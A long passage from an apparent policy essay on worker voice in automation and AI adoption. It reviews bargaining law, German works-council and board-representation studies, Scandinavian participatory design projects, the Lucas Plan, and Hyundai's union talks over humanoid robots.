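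The PRO Act would make it easier to form a union, stop employers from permanently replacing strikers, and let arbitrators settle a first contract when negotiations fail. These changes would bring more workers into collective bargaining, where they could raise AI along with pay. The Act wouldn't settle whether employers have to bargain over the decision to automate. Congress could do that by making automation a mandatory subject of bargaining. South Korea made a broader change in 2026, when it extended lawful labour disputes to business decisions that affect working conditions.

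The employers' best arguments against a wider duty to bargain are in *First National Maintenance*. The Court accepted that managers may need speed, flexibility and secrecy, and that a union could use bargaining to cause delay even when it had no workable alternative. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes the PRO Act, partly because arbitrators who don't run the business could write its first union contract.

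A company needs secrecy when it is negotiating a merger or developing a product that a rival could copy. It has less need for secrecy when it is buying ready-made software that the rival can buy too. Speed also matters less if the system takes a year to install, since the employer can negotiate while testing it. The objection that bargaining would cause pointless delay is stronger, because some decisions leave a union with nothing to offer. A rule that required bargaining when the main aim was to save labour costs would meet much of that objection, because workers can offer savings of their own in those cases. Employers would then have a reason to describe every purchase as an improvement in quality, so the union would need to see the business case.

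### A hospital arbitration in Ontario

Ontario's hospital workers can't lawfully strike, so an arbitration board writes the contract when they and their employers can't agree. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes an award of 17 August 2026 that covered 14,000 allied and paramedical employees at 57 hospitals. Their union, OPSEU, wanted notice whenever the hospitals anticipated using AI. The board refused and found no need to change the contract's article on technological change, whose wording was already broad enough to cover changes related to AI.

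The union lost, even though it had asked only for notice, not a power to refuse. The decision may still be useful, because the union can quote the board's reasoning if a hospital later claims that an AI scheduling program isn't a technological change. But an article written for older equipment might apply only once a change is definite or jobs are at risk, and OPSEU wanted notice earlier, when a hospital only expected to use AI.

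The award also shows a limit of leaving such questions to arbitrators. They usually try to reproduce the contract the two sides would have reached themselves, so they hesitate to add terms that few other contracts contain. A German conciliation committee has a clearer task on monitoring because the statute already requires the employer to get either the council's agreement or the committee's decision, whereas OPSEU first had to persuade the board that AI needed a separate rule.

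### What the employer owes when workers object

If adjusters tell their employer that they don't want the new claims software, their objection has a different legal effect in each system.

| Legal status of workers' wishes | Where it applies | What happens if workers object |
|---|---|---|
| None, though workers must be told | The AI Act's duty to inform, from December 2027; US notice of mass layoffs | The employer can go ahead |
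| Information | German consultation on planned technology; the EU's 2002 directive; the Platform Work Directive | The employer has to listen and can then go ahead |
| A bargaining claim | US bargaining over decisions or effects; German talks on major changes; Ontario contract negotiations | The employer has to negotiate, and in Germany and Ontario a third party can impose some terms |
| A condition of lawful change | German codetermination over monitoring and retraining | The employer needs the council's agreement or the conciliation committee's decision |

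None of these laws generally requires workers' consent to automate their tasks. German law comes closest, but it requires consent for the monitoring, and an insurer can sometimes avoid this requirement by changing what the software records. The adjusters' wish to keep the work then serves as information for the insurer, or as grounds for compensation if enough of them stand to lose from the change.

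## What happens in companies where workers have a say

Employers often warn that giving workers a say over new machines discourages owners from investing, leaving their companies with less machinery and eventually fewer jobs. Economists can test this warning because Germany and some of its neighbours have long given a say to some workforces but not others.

### The hold-up hypothesis

The warning rests on what economists call the hold-up hypothesis, which says that owners invest less if they expect workers to take a share of the return. (Hold-out, in which one worker with a veto refuses to settle, is a separate problem.)

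Suppose an insurer could spend 100 million euros on its own claims system, which would bring in 130 million. The insurer could resell the system for only 40 million, because it wouldn't suit any other company's files. The system is therefore worth 90 million more in use than on the market, and workers who can disrupt its use can bargain for part of that difference. If they get half, the insurer keeps 85 million, less than it spent. An insurer that foresees this won't build the system, despite the 30 million gain it would have produced. A system with the same cost and resale price would have to bring in at least 160 million for the insurer to build it. If workers could get only a tenth of the difference, 107 million would be enough.

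Hold-up therefore occurs only if workers can take a large share of the returns and the owner can't undo the investment. An insurer that pays an AI vendor for each claim settled can cancel the contract, so it has much less to fear from hold-up than one that builds its own system.

Some theories predict that giving workers a say leads to more automation. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, point out that representatives who push up wages or make dismissals harder make machines more attractive than people. Managers might even automate to weaken a workforce that strikes. So if companies where workers have a say use more technology, that alone doesn't show that the workers wanted it.

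### A third of the seats on the board

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with control rights would consume their company's assets and make it hard to raise capital. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining tested this prediction in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2020), using a German reform. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and often has to approve big investments. Until 1994, nearly all stock corporations, even small ones, had to give workers' representatives a third of the seats on this board. The reform removed this requirement for corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older corporations had to keep their workers' representatives.

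Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after it. This is much better than comparing companies that chose worker directors with companies that didn't, because the founding date determined which corporations had to have them. Founders had little time to react, since politicians agreed on the compromise only in late May, and there was no rush to register companies after the deadline. Older corporations couldn't escape the requirement by registering again. To check that the difference in age didn't explain the results, the researchers made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

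Corporations with worker directors had roughly 56–80% more fixed assets per worker (0.44 to 0.59 log points). Fixed assets include buildings, machines and patents. These estimates are imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero, but a large fall is very unlikely. Total fixed assets were higher by a similar amount, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Wages were hardly different in companies where workers sat on the board. After adjusting for who worked there, Jäger and colleagues estimated the effect on pay at 0.4% to 2.3% and ruled out anything above about 4%. Pay was also no more closely linked to a company's productivity. Workers weren't taking a larger share of the return, so owners had little reason to hold back investment. These results are evidence against Jensen and Meckling's forecast, but we can't learn from them what owners would do if workers were strong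 enough to take half the return.

A third of the board seats doesn't give workers that strength, though a veto over technology might. Shareholders can outvote the worker directors, although supervisory boards usually decide unanimously. Most of the corporations were also small, and fewer than 7% of those founded after the reform reached 500 employees.

It isn't clear why the capital stock was larger. Worker directors may take a longer view than shareholders and push for investment that keeps a site open. Or executives may want to run a bigger company, and worker directors may support them in spending money that shareholders would rather receive as dividends. The researchers found no fall in profitability, though they had no data on dividends. The figures also don't show whether machines replaced people or helped them. Employment was slightly higher in corporations with worker directors, but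 the estimate is too imprecise to rule out job losses.

An adjuster whose employer wants to hand her work to a vendor would care more about whether worker directors reduce outsourcing. An earlier version of the study by Jäger and colleagues reported that they did, but the effect was close to zero in the final version, which used a smaller sample of companies. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the earlier result.

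### Advice without power in Finland

Finland introduced a much weaker form of representation in 1991. Workers in firms with at least 150 employees gained a right to be represented in management, and employers and staff could negotiate how. Most firms settled on an advisory council. If the two sides couldn't agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on the board or a management body, whichever the firm preferred. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared firms above and below the threshold before and after the law.

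Labour productivity rose by about 7% in the firms the law covered, although the true figure could be from 1% to 14%. The share of workers who lost their jobs and became non-employed each year fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14%. Profit margins didn't change, and firms didn't stay just below 150 workers to avoid the law, as they might have if they had expected it to be expensive.

Those are good results for a right to little more than consultation, and they suggest that managers learned something useful from listening. Like the weekly meetings in the Chinese clothing factory, the councils seem to have raised output without giving workers power over decisions. But Finland was in a deep recession at the time, which may have made warnings of layoffs and discussions of alternatives unusually valuable. A second law, which extended shop-floor representation to smaller firms in 2008, had little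 effect. Neither law was about technology, so the gains may have come from better communication on other subjects.

### Robots and works councils

The closest evidence on automation comes from German plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, paired about 8,800 production workers in these plants with similar workers in plants that had never used robots. Both workers in each pair were in the same industry and type of occupation, and either both plants had a works council or neither did. The researchers then compared how robots changed workers' prospects in plants with councils and in plants without them.

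Robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay at their plant if it had a council, but not if it didn't. In a plant with 100 production workers, where 12 would typically leave within three years, that means about four more would stay. Robots also made workers without a council about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job anywhere, while workers with a council were no less likely to have one.

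Older workers had the most to lose. Without a council, workers aged 55 to 60 were about 3 percentage points less likely to be employed three years after the robots arrived. Younger workers who left mostly found new jobs. Councils also protected people in simple manual jobs from pay cuts, so they earned about 3.5% more than they would have without a council. Staff outside production may have borne part of the cost. In a shorter account of the research, Findeisen and colleagues say councils limited their earnings gains.

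Councils improved job security only where employers could easily find replacements. Where labour was scarce, plants kept their workers with or without a council. This suggests that councils matter most when many employers are cutting the same kind of job. If several insurers automated claims handling at once, many adjusters would be out of work, and an insurer without a council would have little reason to keep its own.

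Findeisen and colleagues also compared the plants themselves. The table gives the gap between robot-buying plants with a council and those without one, adjusted for size, industry and a few other characteristics.

| Gap associated with a council | Before the robots | Around their arrival | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in training | 5 points higher | 15 points higher | 7 points higher |
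| Value added per worker | 12% higher | 16% higher | 30% higher |
| New hires in half a year | 3 fewer | 7 fewer | 4 fewer |

Only the gaps in training and hiring around the robots' arrival, and in productivity afterwards, are statistically significant. The plants with councils evidently retrained the people they had instead of recruiting new ones. The average plant hired 14 people in half a year around the time it bought robots, so seven fewer is a large difference. Total employment was about the same with or without a council. Existing staff were thus more secure partly because fewer new people were hired, and those who missed out on jobs had no vote in the council's elections.

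The plants with councils had as many robots per worker as the others, but the share of their robots that worked behind a fence was 17 percentage points higher. Such robots are large, fast and dangerous to stand beside. Cheaper robots, which are more often designed to work alongside people, were somewhat less common, although that difference could be chance. Worker participation in these plants seems to have come with heavier automation and more retraining, whereas many of its supporters hope it will steer employers towards machines that help people with their tasks. Heavier automation with retraining may suit workers just as well if they keep their jobs.

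Findeisen and colleagues suggest that works councils make displacing workers more expensive, so plants buy robots only when the gains are large. A German social plan similarly discourages an insurer from buying claims software that would save it very little. If the robots that plants decided not to buy would have been wasteful, society is better off without them. But nobody can tell whether they would have been wasteful from the productivity of plants that bought robots, because those figures leave out the purchases that other plants decided against.

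The study found no significant difference in how often plants with and without councils adopted robots, but councils could have prevented a good deal of adoption without the survey detecting it. Only 1.6% of the plants in the comparison were new adopters. The estimated adoption rate was 0.4 percentage points lower for plants with a council, with a margin of error from 1.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher.

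Selection is also a problem, because workers have to take the initiative to elect a council, and plants that have one tend to be bigger, more productive and better paying. Comparing workers only with others of the same council status partly addresses this, and the results on job security held after further adjustments for plant size and other investments. The comparisons in the table lack these safeguards, and Findeisen and colleagues call them descriptive. They could reflect good management, since good managers might both get on with a council and choose good robots.

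The results may also depend on growth. Plants that buy robots usually expand, often by taking business from competitors, so they have work for the people they retrain. An insurer that automates its claims processing doesn't get more claims as a result, so a council there would be trying to keep people in an office with less work. Workers at competing plants or insurers aren't represented on any council.

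### Which technology workers accept

Studies of other technologies have reached different conclusions about whether workplaces with worker representation use them more or less. In a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European establishments, Belloc and colleagues found that those with employee representation were more likely to use both robots and advanced digital tools, such as software that analyses production data. They found little evidence that employers were automating to avoid dealing with their workers. The link didn't depend on past strikes or on how much influence representatives had over dismissals, and it was stronger in countries with weak job protection. It largely disappeared once they accounted for representatives' influence on training and the organisation of work, which suggests that representatives may have helped staff adapt to the technology.

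A survey at a single point in time can't show which came first, so Belloc and colleagues also studied Italy, where workers have a right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. They compared firms just above and just below that size, which should otherwise be much alike. Representation raised the share of firms buying advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no significant effect on robots. It also increased training, with no sign of a change in hiring or departures. However, the results vary with the statistical method, and they may not apply to larger firms, because in a firm of about 15 employees the owner probably knows every worker.

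Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018) found the opposite in Germany. They used a 2016 survey in which employers rated their digital equipment from 1 to 10 against that of others in their industry. Plants with works councils rated themselves higher overall, but they also tend to be larger. Among otherwise similar plants, those with a council rated themselves at 5.8 and those without one at 6.1. The gap is small and depends on managers' opinions of their rivals, and Genz and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from it. Stettes, in *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*, found that German companies with and without worker representation did not differ significantly in the number of digital technologies they used in 2022.

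The type of work mattered in both studies. In the European survey, Belloc and colleagues found that the link between representation and robots came from industries with a lot of unpleasant and physically demanding work. In the German survey, Genz and colleagues found that the digital gap was largest, at 5.9 against 6.3, where nobody did physically hard work, and that it vanished where everybody did. This fits the idea that representatives pass on their colleagues' wishes, since people are usually glad to have machines do heavy physical work. It also suggests that a council might slow technology down in a claims office.

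Older research on unions is also mixed. Belloc and colleagues cite several studies that found lower investment in unionised companies and others that found no such effect. One study found lower investment especially in industries whose equipment is hard to resell, which hold-up would explain. Unions bargain over pay and can strike, so they are better placed than a minority of worker directors to take a share of the return. Hold-up may therefore be a real problem in some industries even though there is no sign of it in German boardrooms.

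### Artificial intelligence since 2024

Evidence on AI is still thin. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils that runs until September 2028, describes the role of worker voice as largely unstudied. Existing surveys suggest at least that councils and AI are compatible. Gasparro and Wiemann (2026) report in *Nutzung und Verwendung von KI* that establishments in the German state of Baden-Württemberg use AI more often if they have a works council. But this may reflect the size of the establishments, as the raw German figures on digital equipment did.

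The most detailed survey, reported in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), covers 440 German companies with works councils and at least 50 employees. In 2025, 62% of them used AI in regular operations, up from 50% a year earlier. *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) reports that 24% of all German establishments used generative AI in 2025. These figures make it unlikely that works councils generally block AI, but they don't show that councils encourage it, because the two surveys measure different things and the first favours larger companies and industries suited to AI.

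Krzywdzinski and Wotschack also asked managers what they did with the productivity gains from AI. Among companies that had such gains, 82% used them to improve products and eliminate errors, 70% to reduce overtime, 47% to make work less intense and 40% to cut staff. The researchers rightly stress that higher productivity needn't mean fewer jobs, but two companies in five is still a lot. The answers come from managers, who may prefer to talk about better products. Since every company had a council, we can't tell whether staff cuts would have been more common without one.

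Works councils don't seem very worried that AI will cut jobs. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2026), a foundation close to the unions, reports that in 2025, 5.5% of private-sector works councils expected AI to cut jobs, down from 8% in 2023, while 12.5% thought it was creating them. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey, by contrast, about a third of council members saw a slight decline in employment. The results may differ because the surveys covered different companies or worded their questions differently.

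Having a council also doesn't guarantee workers a say. Only 53% of the councils in Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey took part in introducing new technology, and only 35% took part in planning it, although German law entitles them to be consulted during planning. 17% had used their right to an outside expert on AI. The number of companies with a special agreement on AI rose from four to 31 in a year, so more councils are starting to use their rights. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack don't report whether the companies that cut staff had left their councils out, which would be the most useful thing to know about an insurer with a council and a new claims system.

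## Design projects led by workers and unions

Most of the German works councils in that survey had no part in planning new technology. In the 1970s some Scandinavian unions tried to get involved at that stage, and the researchers who worked with them developed participatory design.

### Metalworkers study their employers' computers

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to do its own research on the computer systems that employers were using to plan and control production. It worked with Kristen Nygaard, a mathematician and computer scientist. Employers and unions had run joint projects before, but Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe this as the first major research project that a Norwegian union carried out without employers.

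The researchers first planned to study a few systems themselves, survey the union's goals and report back. Ehn writes in *Scandinavian Design* that this plan failed because the union had no settled aims that a report could serve, whereas managers had discussed planning systems for decades and knew how to use a consultant's report. So union members at four workplaces formed their own investigation groups, chose problems they knew from the shop floor and called on the researchers for help. They met for two to three hours at least twice a week. One group assessed a production information system still under development, and others worked on subjects such as reorganising an assembly line.

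The project led to data agreements, which regulate how employers introduce computer systems. The first was a local agreement in early 1974, and the national union and employer federations signed another in April 1975. Management had to inform shop stewards as early as possible, before carrying out its decisions, and in language that non-specialists could understand. It also had to give them access to all documentation on the software and hardware. Many workplaces then elected data shop stewards to handle these matters. Speaking in New Zealand, Nygaard said the main provisions also covered retraining and taking part in developing systems, according to Papers Past's *Agreements on new technology 'still few'*. Stewards could read the plans and object to them, but the employer still decided.

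### A repair shop in Örebro

In one case from DEMOS, a Swedish successor to the Norwegian project, the union sat on the employer's committees but gained almost no influence. In 1974 the state railway told the union at its locomotive repair shop in Örebro that it would introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Project groups interviewed the repair workers and broke their work into tiny steps, such as fetching two tools, crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. The computer would then set the order and timing of the steps. Each project group had at least one union representative, but Ehn says managers and consultants kept the discussion technical and left the basic question of how to plan the work in future off the agenda.

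After two years the union formed its own group of 14 and asked the DEMOS researchers to check the timings. Together they decided that the timings mattered much less than the risk of deskilling, because the system could reduce skilled repairers to following instructions. The union demanded a halt until the two sides had an agreement on codetermination, and management officially accepted this. Two new planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a technician, then worked out an alternative. Every repairer would learn the whole job, from dismantling to final assembly, and teams would plan their own work. A technical specialist who checked the proposals made only minor changes.

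From 1977, Swedish law required employers to negotiate before making major changes, but they could decide alone if the talks failed. A later evaluation credited the progress at Örebro partly to the union's work and its agreement on computer systems, and partly to a new managing director whose ideas about efficiency largely matched the union's. It's hard to say how much the union would have achieved under a director who disagreed.

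### Wooden mice and cardboard printers

Ehn and his colleagues concluded from these projects that local unions could achieve only a limited amount with the systems on the market, many of which left little room for skill. The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, aimed to design a better system. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union initiated it because computers were threatening its members' work on newspapers, particularly page make-up (arranging text and pictures). About fifteen people took part, and two Swedish public bodies provided most of the money, according to Lundin's *Designing Democracy* (2011).

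In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues look back on the project, in which they took part. Five members were graphic workers, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus. The workers began by teaching the researchers their craft, while the researchers taught them what computers could and couldn't do. The group also visited newspapers, laboratories and suppliers. Communication broke down when the researchers tried to describe the work with information-flow diagrams, which meant little to people who knew the job by doing it.

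Mock-ups worked much better. The researchers made a mouse out of wood, a laser printer out of cardboard and menus out of paper, and used sequences of slides to stand in for the screen. The graphic workers could then lay out a page with these and find out what they needed. Someone who reaches for a tool that isn't there will notice a gap that nobody thought to mention in an interview. The group also had a box of waxed cards for trying out different ways of dividing the work, and a computer workstation for more advanced prototypes.

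In 1983 the project published specifications of what workers should require from new technology, and unions used them in bargaining. The project also contributed to TIPS, a text and image processing system that the state-owned publisher Liber was developing for about $10 million. The image-processing part went into production at Aftonbladet, a Stockholm newspaper.

Aftonbladet adopted the technology but not the new way of working. UTOPIA's members were supposed to help decide how staff would organise their work around the system and what training they needed. Kraft and Bansler (1992) report in *The Collective Resource Approach* that management refused to cooperate and that the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. Liber then ran short of money before TIPS was ready for the market, and sold the rights to a company that mainly wanted the image processing.

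The project still showed that graphic workers could help specify advanced tools that used their skills. It is less clear whether the project saved their jobs. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. But Swedish unions were also much stronger, which could explain the difference even if UTOPIA had no effect.

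### Why so few workplaces followed

Kraft and Bansler concluded that these projects had not greatly affected everyday practice in Scandinavian workplaces. One reason was the time they required. If a group of 14, as at Örebro, met as often as the Norwegian groups did, meetings alone would take 56 to 84 hours of its members' time a week, or about one and a half to two full-time jobs. Few local unions could spare that much time, and the members also had to learn enough about computers to argue with the employer's experts.

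National unions also had doubts. They had spent decades building close relations with employers, and local groups that investigated management with the help of radical academics could upset those relations. Danish studies that Kraft and Bansler cite found that workers often became involved after management had made the important decisions, and that some unions cared more about recruiting members from other unions than about influencing the technology. Danish employers had to inform workers of their plans and hear their response, but workers couldn't veto the plans.

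Ehn, who led UTOPIA, puts more emphasis on small countries' shortage of money and technical expertise, and on unions' failure to cooperate with each other. What happened at Aftonbladet supports his second point. A system designed around graphic workers' skills affects who lays out the page, which also mattered to journalists. Participatory design can therefore have the same weakness as a vote among staff, which is that it favours the people who take part.

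The projects' methods spread much further than their politics. In 2000, Bødker and colleagues wrote that early work with users and prototypes had become a standard to which most developers "pay at least lip service". They also admitted that they had become "more of designers than of politicians".

### The Lucas Aerospace plan

In Britain, workers at Lucas Aerospace tried to influence what their company made as well as how they made it. Lucas supplied aircraft systems, and about half its output was for defence. It laid off some 5,000 people between 1970 and 1975. Shop stewards from its 13 sites had formed a joint committee, the "combine", and in November 1974 a delegation of 33 met Tony Benn, the Labour industry secretary. Benn encouraged them to write their own plan for the company, and they launched it in January 1976.

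McLoughlin (2017), in *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*, describes how the combine gathered ideas at quarterly meetings, where a steward from each site presented proposals. *The Lucas Plan*, a short history of the campaign, adds that the combine approached academics and often revived medical or social products the company had dropped to concentrate on military contracts. The finished plan had more than 150 product ideas, a market analysis and an inventory of the company's skills and equipment, according to MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan*. The products included kidney machines, heat pumps and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails. The stewards also wanted production methods that would give workers more control over machines, much as the repairers in Örebro did.

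Management rejected the plan. According to a union press release quoted in Hansard's *Lucas Aerospace*, the record of a parliamentary debate, management said the existing products were "the best guarantee of employment". The stewards pointed out that the company announced closures almost exactly two years later. The closures undermine management's reason, but they don't show that the plan would have saved the jobs. A company that sells fuel systems to a few aircraft makers might do badly at selling kidney machines to hospitals, and somebody would have had to risk money to find out. The combine also wanted control over production, so managers may have feared that accepting even one good idea would mean giving up their right to choose the products.

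The government didn't help either. Benn was sympathetic, but other Labour ministers thought the combine would upset a defence industry that provided jobs and export earnings. They referred the combine to the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, which was unsympathetic. The combine couldn't make the company, the government or the national unions act on its detailed plan. A German works council today could make the employer discuss such a plan, but not adopt it.

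In Science for the People's *The Lucas Plan*, the surviving stewards say that their plan raised morale and won public support, which helped them defeat repeated attempts to cut jobs and close plants. They aren't neutral, but it's plausible that the plan made redundancies harder to justify even though nobody adopted it. If so, it helped by strengthening the workers' resistance, and the quality of its product ideas mattered less.

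### Participation washing

Lucas's managers refused openly, but an employer can instead invite workers to take part, change nothing important and then cite their participation as evidence of support. Critics of AI development call this participation washing. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 critique by Sloane and colleagues, who warned that involvement often takes something from people without giving them power. For example, adjusters might spend weeks improving a program by correcting its mistakes, then learn that the insurer had decided on the job cuts before they started. The paper also cites research finding that most participation in AI projects comes after developers have made the main design decisions.

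The early Scandinavian researchers knew that workers in management's project groups could end up as "hostages", as Kraft and Bansler put it. The word fairly describes the union representatives at Örebro before the union started its own investigation. The remedy was for the union to join the employer's groups only if it also had a group of its own.

In *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order* (Bansler and Kraft, 1994), the same two critics accused later researchers of dropping that remedy while still talking about democracy. They argued that better tools for a few workers do little about the pace of work or "whether there will be any work at all". They expected American managers, who rarely faced a union, to pick the methods that raised output and ignore the rest.

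They were replying to Morten Kyng, a Danish computer scientist who had worked on the union projects. Kyng and his co-author Greenbaum had written that cooperation between designers and users was a first step towards workplace democracy, because it gave workers more choices and let more voices be heard. In *Creating conditions for participation*, Bødker accepts that companies in the 1990s were very different from the settings of the union projects, but argues that those projects still have a lot to teach about making participation possible. Bødker and colleagues add that Swedish production later changed in the direction unions had wanted in the early 1980s, with strong support from top management. Workers can evidently gain from changes they have no power to impose, but unemployment was high and unions were weaker at the time, so managers could choose which of the unions' ideas to use.

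The defenders are right that taking part can be worthwhile even when workers have no power to decide, as it was in the Chinese clothing factory. The critics' objection applies when an employer treats workers' attendance as consent, or asks them about something it has already decided. An insurer that has signed a three-year contract for claims software can still honestly consult its adjusters on which claims the software should handle, as long as it tells them the purchase is final and doesn't later claim that they chose the software.

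### Participatory AI

Elmqvist and colleagues want to revive the principles of the union era for AI. Most of them are at Aarhus University, where some of UTOPIA's researchers worked. They argue that the conditions of the 1970s have returned, except that the machines now automate intellectual work. Making AI models easier to explain or use doesn't settle who controls them. They think people who use an AI system or live with its consequences should have a say in its conception, training and use, and should keep negotiating over it as it changes.

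Unions are well placed to negotiate, as Örebro illustrates. A single adjuster at a design workshop lacks the time to study the system and the standing to demand a halt, and a union can provide both. The German union federation's proposal to involve works councils before a company buys an AI system would by law give staff the chance to negotiate. But somebody still has to pay for the hours this takes, and the staff who negotiate may still neglect colleagues whose work the system also affects.

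In *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, a study of journalists, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) interviewed ten people at an independent local newsroom in continental Europe. The interviewees judged AI less by its efficiency than by how it would be introduced. They wanted to keep editorial control, know who was accountable and understand the tools. Time was also one of their main concerns, and they wanted the newsroom to treat participation as part of the job rather than an extra burden.

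Sorrentino and colleagues measure participation along two dimensions. Depth is how much influence people have, from being aware of a system to helping build the arrangements it depends on. Scope is where they have that influence, from their own work and team up to the whole organisation and public rules. A ladder like Arnstein's measures only depth. Scope matters too, because people can have deep influence over a narrow area. A reporter might write all the instructions for her desk's transcription tool but have no part in deciding whether the newsroom uses AI to write articles, so it would be misleading for her employer to call her "fully involved" in both decisions.

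The framework also lets people join gradually and by choice, which suits a newsroom with deadlines. But an adjuster too busy to take part will still have to use the software, and the people with time may not be the ones whose jobs are at risk. Voluntary participation therefore works better for adapting a tool than for deciding on redundancies, where everyone affected needs a representative. Ten interviews in one newsroom can't show how well the framework would work in a large company.

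Workers who take part in design projects should be able to say no to a tool. For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) held workshops with 15 designers of digital products in the United States, Canada and South Korea. The designers weighed AI's speed against its effects on their skills and professional worth, but company rules and norms also shaped what they could do. Cha and colleagues call for ways to give workers more control over whether, when and how their organisations use AI.

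### When an outside supplier builds the model

UTOPIA's graphic workers helped specify a system while a supplier was still developing it. An insurer today will more often buy software that runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt to particular uses. Training one can cost more than a billion dollars. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community-based process can overcome that barrier, and they concentrate on the systems built on top of these models. There are exceptions among narrower tools, such as a project they cite in which people without formal training helped develop machine translation for more than 30 African languages.

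Researchers call the limit on what users can influence a "participatory ceiling". As Sorrentino and colleagues describe it, users can shape how an organisation uses a tool but have no part in decisions about its adoption, its objectives or the infrastructure behind it. The supplier controls only some of those decisions. For claims software, they might be divided as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | What adjusters could influence |
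|---|---|---|
| How to train the underlying model | The AI company | Almost nothing |
| How to adapt it to insurance | The software vendor, sometimes with the insurer | Which past claims serve as examples, and what counts as a correct answer |
| How to configure it | The vendor and the insurer | When the program must pass a claim to a person, and what reasons it gives |
| Whether to buy it | The insurer | Which tests it has to pass first |
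| How to organise the work around it | The insurer | Who can overrule it, who answers for its mistakes, and what happens to the hours saved |

The last two rows probably matter most to the adjusters, and the supplier controls neither. An insurer may be truthful in saying "the vendor decides that" about the model, but not about the redundancies. Having a say over the model is no substitute for having a say over the job. At Aftonbladet, graphic workers had helped to design the technology, and management still refused to reorganise the work.

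Suppliers create a new difficulty because they can change the model after the adjusters have tested it. Software that passed difficult injury claims to a person in March might settle them itself in June. The insurer's contract could require the supplier to give notice of updates, and the insurer could let the adjusters repeat their tests. A small insurer may not have the bargaining power to get such terms. Bødker and colleagues met an earlier version of this problem at a branch of the Danish labour inspectorate, which used standard software. Staff could adapt it to local needs, but someone also had to deal with the technology at the level of the whole organisation.

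Unions can also put pressure on suppliers through the market. TCO, a Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, developed a label for computer equipment that met its environmental standards. By 2000 more than 100 million people worldwide were using labelled computers or screens, most without knowing that a union was behind the label. A similar label for workplace AI could require suppliers to document their systems, announce updates and let users overrule decisions. It would be harder to run, because an AI system would need retesting after every major update, while a screen stays much the same after its laboratory test.

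## Strikes and bargaining over automation

The Swedish unions' label put pressure on suppliers through their customers, but a union that can stop production can put pressure on the employer directly. Unions have recently done this at Hyundai Motor in South Korea, on the docks of the US East and Gulf Coasts, and in Hollywood, with very different results.

### Hyundai's robots

Hyundai Motor Group owns Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the humanoid robot Atlas. In January 2026, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced the group's robot strategy and said its robots were made to assist and work with people. Hyundai plans to use Atlas at its Georgia factory from 2028. Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks* reports that the group plans to deploy more than 25,000 robots, including Atlas, across Hyundai and Kia plants. According to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid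 robot deployment* (2026), the company says the robots will mostly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid.

The savings could be very large. The Korea Times' *‘Yellow envelope law' meets age of robot workers* (2026) cites analysts who estimate that maintaining one Atlas robot costs about 14 million won ($9,700) a year, while an employee costs Hyundai about 130 million. The maintenance figure leaves out the price of the robot, and it isn't clear how much work an Atlas will do. But even if Hyundai needed three robots to replace one worker, maintaining them would cost 42 million won a year, leaving 88 million for the machines and any deal with the workforce.

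Hyundai Motor's Korean union reacted within weeks, telling members in a letter that "not a single robot" would enter the workplace without an agreement (quoted in ARY News, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026). *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a demand for a veto.

The union's demands in the wage talks, which began in May, were less clear. *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령* (설, 2026) reports that the union wanted Hyundai to guarantee jobs and working conditions, and to be required to consult it before introducing AI or robots. A duty to consult would be much weaker than a veto. But Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Company Faces Second Failed Mediation, Strike Looms* (2026) reported in June that the union still wouldn't accept robots without an agreement. The job guarantee may have mattered more than either consultation or a veto, since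 workers who can't lose their jobs need a veto much less.

The union also wanted a bonus of 30% of the previous year's net profit, higher base pay, new hiring and a retirement age of 65 instead of 60. Lee (2026) puts the bonus at more than 3 trillion won, or over 75 million won per member, in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*.

One of the union's pay demands, for fixed monthly salaries, was partly a response to robots. Hyundai pays its production workers by the hour, so machines that reduce overtime and night work would cut their income even if nobody lost a job. Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) reports that in July the two sides agreed to commission a study of switching to salaries.

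Hyundai initially said that existing laws gave workers enough protection from AI and that it was too early to predict the effect on jobs. It hadn't yet decided whether to use humanoid robots in Korea, so the union was bargaining while the choices were still open, which the unions in Örebro and at Lucas Aerospace rarely managed to do. But the first robots will go to Georgia, where the Korean union doesn't represent the workers.

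### A strike against a management decision

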